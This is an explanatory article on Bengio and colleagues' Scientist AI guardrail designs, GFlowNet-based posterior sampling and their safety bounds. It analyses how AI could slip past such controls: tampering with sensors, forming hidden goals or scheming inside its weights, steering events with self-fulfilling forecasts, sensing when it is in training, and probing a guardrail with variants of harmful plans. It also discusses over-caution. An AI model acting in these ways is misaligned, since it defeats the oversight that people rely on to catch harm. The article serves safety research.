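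Bengio and colleagues saw this effect in a small simulation. An agent chose among ten levers, each with ten yes-or-no features. A lever's average payout was the number of its features that also appeared on a hidden list. Ten features allowed 1,024 possible lists, few enough for exact Bayesian inference. If a payout exceeded a certain limit, an explosion ended the episode. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 turns, a guardrail with α close to zero rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged over the theories.

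Even a guardrail that knew the hidden list often failed to prevent explosions when it allowed actions with a risk of up to 10%. Twenty-five actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The total risk grows with the number of actions, so an AI that takes millions of them would need a very strict limit on each one. Too strict a limit can also be dangerous. In medicine, for example, refusing every treatment can be fatal. The simulation leaves out this danger, because an episode simply ended if the guardrail rejected every lever. Bengio and colleagues list over-caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

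The inclusive set can help prevent sensor tampering. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensors record it. No data can distinguish the two while the sensors work, and an AI that settled on the second might treat disabling the sensors as harmless. With a small enough α, both theories very probably stay in the set. If the theory about harm itself counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

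Neither theorem applies if the true theory is outside the set. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin and two wrong theories. If one theory gives heads a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 for heads or tails is quite normal, and it produces odds of more than 10³⁶ to 1 in favour of a false theory. As the tosses continue, the favoured theory will keep changing. So Bayesian inference protects against overconfidence only if the set of theories is good enough.

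Allowing programs of any length makes the set of theories very broad in principle, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a complete theory of the data would usually be too large to work with. They hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations. The theorems also assume an exact posterior, whereas a trained sampler gives an approximate one. Bengio and colleagues cite DAG-GFlowNet and JSP-GFN among the work suggesting that good approximations are feasible. But an agent might learn to exploit the approximation's errors, and in the abstract of a talk, *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, Bengio asks whether training could create loopholes that make the estimates of harm too low.

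### The 2025 proposal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) developed these ideas into a design for Scientist AI with two main parts. The world model generates causal theories in proportion to their posterior probability. The inference machine, a separate neural network, takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories.

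Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because describing how a world works can be much easier than answering questions about it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network. Just as AlphaGo could generate its own practice games from the rules, the world model would generate synthetic examples to train the inference machine. They expect this to require much less real data than current methods. They also note that model-based systems have generally done less well when they had to learn the rules themselves, as a Scientist AI would.

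The paper lists GFlowNets among several methods that could approximate the posterior over theories, and it cites the DAG-GFlowNet and JSP-GFN papers as demonstrations on causal models. According to the paper, researchers have tried these methods only on specialized theories, short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier AI to generate, and how to scale them further "remains to be shown." The paper also suggests using GFlowNets to find short explanations that make an answer more certain, and to propose informative experiments.

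Averaging has a larger role here than in the 2024 post. The inference machine outputs an average risk, which would be 7% for the drug, and the guardrail compares it with a threshold. Unlike the bounds, an average can be lower than the true risk. Part of the veto remains, because the guardrail can also block an action that would be harmful under any reasonable interpretation of the safety rules. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would build the guardrail by fine-tuning an existing language model, and they would train a full Scientist AI from scratch later. Bengio has since founded a non-profit to pursue the plan, as he describes in *Introducing LawZero*.

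### Is a GFlowNet itself an agent?

A GFlowNet explores explanations by taking actions. As Jain and colleagues point out, these actions are part of the sampler's internal computation and don't happen in an external environment. This makes a GFlowNet a less odd foundation for an AI without goals than its policy and reward may suggest. The prior and the dataset fix DAG-GFlowNet's reward, so nothing the sampler does can change the score of A → B, and gaining money, computers or human approval would not raise that score.

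Bengio and colleagues define agency by three properties: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). They argue that dangerous agency requires all three. A classifier trained to match observed frequencies has no goal, but it gains one if its designers arbitrarily give one class twice as much weight. By this standard, a sampler that matches a posterior has no goal either, because the evidence and the prior determine how much weight each theory gets.

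This reply depends on the reward, not on the GFlowNet algorithm. If the same algorithm were rewarded for profit or political influence, it would search for ways to gain them. Even the proposed experiment generator is a less clear case than DAG-GFlowNet, because people would carry out its suggestions. Bengio and colleagues would have a guardrail check them first.

Answers can also affect the world without any action by the AI. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause a run on it. If several forecasts would each come true once published, accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the AI gives. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the AI what would happen if nobody saw its answer. They also want the system to keep no memory between questions, and each question to have a single correct probability, so that a hidden preference couldn't influence the answer. But a real network only approximates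 that probability, so a hidden preference could still have some influence.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the simplicity prior would also discourage hidden goals, since ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" would make a theory 1,024 times less probable. This penalty applies to the theories the network generates, but not directly to the network's weights, where an unwanted goal could also develop. They expect limited computing power to discourage such goals, because scheming would use up capacity needed for accurate predictions, but they say this threat needs more research.

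The inference machine is closer to an agent than the sampler is. In 2023, Bengio called the question-answering network the "AI Agent" because someone could ask it how to achieve a goal and then follow its answers. The forum post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system asked how to cure cancer might describe a plan that includes building an agent to do it. A user could also write a simple program that repeatedly asks what an agent would do next and carries out each answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this would turn a Scientist AI into an agent. They propose using a second copy of the system to block dangerous answers, but say technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements.

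## What does the 2026 Scientist AI design keep from the graph work?

Much of what a Scientist AI would need to know exists only in human writing. A network that learns to continue such writing also learns to imitate the writers, who have goals and sometimes lie. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design to avoid this imitation. Its central component, the Predictor, is a neural network that takes a statement y and a context x, both in natural language, and estimates the probability that y is true given x, written Q(y | x). Training pushes Q toward P_n(y | x), the exact posterior after n records of data.

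### One claim, from source to answer

The first stage of the design, contextualization, rewrites the training data to mark "someone claimed X" differently from "X is true". Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven results enter as facts. If a company claims in a press release that its new drug does not affect heart rhythm, the dataset records who made the claim, where and when. That record is true even if the drug does affect heart rhythm. The claim itself becomes a latent variable, an unobserved statement whose probability the Predictor estimates.

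*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the benefit with a hypothetical internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would tend to repeat these claims, while the Predictor should only learn more about the people who make them.

Bengio and colleagues set requirements for contextualization but give no algorithm. Someone still has to decide which records in an enormous body of text count as measurements. For example, a published trial result is a measurement to the people who ran the trial but a claim to everyone else. Mistakes are serious because the posterior treats every recorded fact as certain. Bengio and colleagues propose recording most sources as claims and withholding answers when the uncertainty is large. This keeps false statements from being recorded as facts, but it also leaves fewer true facts to learn from.

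The Predictor then weighs the claim as evidence. Suppose it would give the claim a probability of 0.6 without the press release, and that a company with a drug to sell would publish such a statement 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Bayes' rule raises the probability only to about 0.7. If the statement came instead from a hospital that would publish it 90% of the time if true and 10% of the time if false, the probability would rise to 0.93. The records keep the author, venue and date so that the Predictor can learn such differences.

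The third component, the Explainer, is a generative model that proposes unobserved statements that might explain a query. Here it might propose "the drug blocks potassium channels in heart cells". Suppose the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.3, and gives the company's claim a probability of 0.1 if the statement is true and 0.95 if it is false. The average is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95, again about 0.7. If the Predictor's direct answer had been 0.9, its probabilities would have been inconsistent, and the training objective should penalize that. The user can also read the proposed statements as an explanation of the answer.

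During training, the Explainer must also include "X is true" among the statements it proposes whenever a record contains a claim X. This trains the Predictor to evaluate claims even in fields where the data contain few direct facts.

Nobody observes whether most of these statements are true, so their meaning could drift. For example, "The drug does not affect heart rhythm" might come to mean "most doctors would agree that it doesn't". Bengio and colleagues argue that the same words have to fit measurements, paraphrases, translations and contradictory claims from many sources, and that a hidden second meaning would fit them less well. Their argument is more convincing where the data include cases where experts turned out to be wrong. They treat the claim as an assumption and suggest testing it with pairs of queries that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about what someone said.

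The last stage is the guardrail, which belongs to the Scaffold, ordinary code that decides what to release. The designers choose a harmful event H, such as a number of deaths from heart rhythm disorders. Before releasing the answer 0.7, the Scaffold asks the Predictor how probable H is if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It withholds the answer if

log-odds(H | release) − log-odds(H | withhold) ≥ α,

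where α is a threshold. If the two probabilities are 3% and 1%, the odds roughly triple and the difference is 1.12, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. The same check can catch misuse. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives them a 55% chance of success, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the Scaffold returns no prediction.

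The rule assumes that withholding an answer is safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where withholding one is itself risky need a separate analysis. The rule also averages over theories, so a minority theory has no veto, unlike in Bengio's 2024 proposal.

### What carries over from DAG-GFlowNet

In the 2026 design, training must minimize an objective J(Q) that is zero only when Q matches the posterior on every query. A footnote there cites the 2022 DAG-GFlowNet paper as "an early implementation". DAG-GFlowNet doesn't use text and has no Explainer or guardrail, so "early implementation" can only refer to training a network toward a posterior.

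| | DAG-GFlowNet | 2026 design |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Measured columns of a dataset | Natural-language statements, true or false |
| Target | Posterior over graphs | Posterior over the truth of statements |
| What the sampler builds | A complete DAG | A few statements, optionally with a DAG over them |
| Score | Prior times marginal likelihood, from an exact formula | The Predictor's own estimates |
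| Training loss | Squared error in the balance condition | Any objective that is zero only at the posterior |
| Answer to a query | Average over sampled graphs | Direct estimate, or an average over sampled statements |

The 2026 design can still use a DAG to break the joint probability of the statements into a product of conditional probabilities, as in any Bayesian network. The posterior also still covers causal models, which are now programs that give the causes of any statement and the rule connecting those causes to it. DAG-GFlowNet writes out a complete causal model for its handful of variables, but no component of the new design has to do this.

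Bengio and colleagues don't specify a GFlowNet loss or any other formula for J. For graphs, the DAG-GFlowNet loss meets their requirement and is computable because the reward has an exact formula. There is no such formula for the probability of a press release given that a drug blocks potassium channels, so the Predictor has to learn that probability too.

The 2026 design therefore loses a useful check, because Deleu could compare the DAG-GFlowNet sampler with a reward calculated outside the network. In the new design, the Predictor evaluates the Explainer's proposals, so if the Predictor's probabilities are wrong about potassium channels, the average will be wrong too. Training can test those probabilities against each other and against recorded facts, but probabilities that agree with each other can still be wrong about things nobody has measured.

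Missing modes, however, may do less damage in the Scientist AI design. If DAG-GFlowNet never samples a graph, every answer leaves out that graph's probability. The Scientist AI's average includes both the case where an Explainer's statement is true and the case where it is false. With a perfectly consistent Predictor, any choice of statements would give the same answer. Real networks aren't perfectly consistent, and a well-chosen statement makes a hard question easier. If the Explainer never generates a statement about the potassium channels, the answer depends on how accurate the Predictor is about the drug without it.

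### From arrows to sentences

GFlowNets had already moved from graphs to text in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, by Hu, Jain and colleagues (2024). Bengio, one of the co-authors, cites it in the 2026 paper when he and his colleagues introduce the Explainer. Hu and colleagues treat the reasoning Z that leads from a question X to an answer Y as a latent variable:

P(Z | X, Y) = P(X, Z, Y) / Σ P(X, Z′, Y),

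where the sum runs over every possible text Z′. A language model can calculate the numerator for any one text, but the sum is out of reach, just as P(D) is for graphs. Hu and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model as a GFlowNet, with the numerator as its reward.

The sampler writes Z one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Unlike a graph, a text has only one construction order, so the backward probability is always 1. For a text Z and the same text with one more token, Z⁺, the balance condition becomes

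R(Z⁺) P(stop | Z) = R(Z) P(Z⁺ | Z) P(stop | Z⁺).

This is the DAG-GFlowNet condition without P_B. Hu and colleagues use a version that also compares texts several tokens apart. In one demonstration, they asked a language model for random whole numbers within a range. Ordinary reinforcement learning trained it to stay within the range, but it still produced some numbers much more often than others. GFlowNet training made the distribution close to uniform.

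The reward in this method is the probability that a language model gives to a text, not the probability that the text is true, so a common but mistaken argument can score well. Bengio and colleagues intend contextualization to fix this problem by giving the truth of each claim its own variable.

### Why the Predictor should have no goals

Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor non-agentic because nothing in its training should make it prefer one future to another. Their central requirement, consequence invariance, is that training must never reward a Predictor for what its answers cause in the world. This rules out rewarding answers that users like and choosing between saved versions of the network according to what happened after their release. The dataset stays fixed throughout a training run, and later observations can be added only for a new run. The Predictor may still learn to forecast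 the effects of its own answers.

Accuracy alone wouldn't prevent a Predictor from steering events. In an example from the paper, a counter moves one step left or right each turn. If the published forecast for a step to the right is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the true probability of that step. A Predictor with a hidden preference for position 10 could forecast a 75% chance of a step to the right when the counter is below 10 and a 25% chance when it is above 10. Every forecast would be accurate, and the counter would drift toward 10.

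The formal version of consequence invariance uses symmetry. If we can swap possible futures without changing the past or their prior probabilities, training must treat the swapped version of a Predictor exactly like the original. In the example, the symmetry swaps left and right. A Predictor with the same symmetry that forecasts 75% at position 5 must forecast 25% at position −5, which pushes the counter away from 10. It therefore can't steer toward 10 from both sides, but it could still steer toward zero, because swapping left and right leaves zero in place.

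Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry. A partly trained network generally doesn't, so they require it only of the training process. They acknowledge that this requirement is hard to test from outside. They argue informally, without a complete proof, that the symmetry rules out rewards for consequences.

When several forecasts would each come true, the Scaffold chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit, for instance by taking the one with the lowest risk of harm. To find these forecasts, it looks for values of q that satisfy

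q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

The Predictor must therefore predict what would happen if it gave an answer other than its own. Fornasiere and colleagues call making such predictions accurately an open problem.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Even without a reward for steering, training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The paper's main theorem bounds the probability of this. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. Now group all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band among randomly initialized networks. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band. At every step of training,

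P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If R_shell is one in a trillion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C_bad is also a trillion, the bound is 1, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Given that C_bad exists, the inequality is proved, because the limit holds within each band and so also holds for the average over all bands. But only informal arguments support the claim that the product is small, and neither factor can be calculated directly in practice.

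Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell should be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, over 100 dangerous turns each. If 1% of Predictors misjudged any given turn, and the errors were independent, only a fraction of 10^(−20,000) would misjudge all 10,000.

An appendix treats a Predictor's errors as a random direction in a very high-dimensional space, instead of relying on independence. For example, if the errors that matter for H occupy 10,000 of a million dimensions, they make up 1% of the total squared error on average, and the chance that they make up 2% or more is below 10^(−849). The appendix also notes that such estimates can fail badly if dangerous errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

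The weak point is that errors in a neural network often have a common cause. A network that has learned to treat all advice from this chatbot as harmless makes all 10,000 errors at once. Bengio and colleagues reply that such broad errors would put the network in a different loss band. But R_shell is the maximum over all bands, so the network still counts toward the bound. Random networks also almost never have a low loss, so it is very hard to estimate the fraction of dangerous ones in the bands where training should end. Finding many dangerous Predictors in a band would refute a small R_shell, but failing to find any wouldn't confirm it.

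C_bad has to cover hidden optimizers, goal-seeking processes that form inside a network although the loss never rewarded them. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a process would either appear in the Explainer's statements or have to produce coordinated errors about harm, which the loss penalizes. They require training to give significant weight to questions about harm, since otherwise these errors would hardly affect the average loss. They concede that a network might contain beliefs that never appear in its statements. In that case, the argument depends on nothing in training favouring the hidden process. This assumption is plausible for goals about the world, but it does not measure C_bad.

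The theorem also measures danger against the exact posterior, whereas Bengio's 2024 theorems bounded harm under the true theory. If the data contain no sign that a drug stops the heart, a Predictor that recommends it doesn't count as dangerous. The theorem doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, the paper gives a weaker result, that a Predictor that converges to the posterior becomes as safe as the posterior would be with the same guardrail. This separately assumes that many individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable risk.

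### Tests so far and the extension to agents

In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that they were testing each component at increasing scales. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that LawZero released the design in July with proposals for experiments. The one experimental paper on LawZero's research page tests existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, not the Scientist AI design. The experimenters masked some of a model's internal activations or added noise to them while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. Some training methods use the same kind of masking, so a network might be able to tell when it is in training, which would matter for safety tests of a Predictor.

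The design may also be ready too late to matter. It involves training a model from random weights on a new kind of dataset, while other developers can keep improving the models they have. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor could in principle match the predictive power of a language model with the same architecture, data and computing power, but they haven't tested this. They also suggest experimenting with fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data, which could provide evidence sooner. LawZero plans to offer Scientist AI as a guardrail for other companies' agents, so it wouldn't have to replace those agents to be useful.

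LawZero says it is currently researching agentic extensions. In the simplest arrangement, the guardrail checks each action an untrusted agent proposes. The whole system is then an agent, even if the Predictor is not. For searches and other tools, Bengio and colleagues would let a learned component choose what to do only if its success is measured by better prediction, never by its effects on the world.

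The 2026 theorem doesn't establish that such a system is safe. An agent that keeps proposing variations of a harmful plan can eventually find one that the guardrail misses. If the guardrail misses one harmful plan in a thousand, and the misses are independent, an agent that proposes a thousand such plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial queries, the safety of agents built on the Predictor, and systems with several interacting Predictors to future work.
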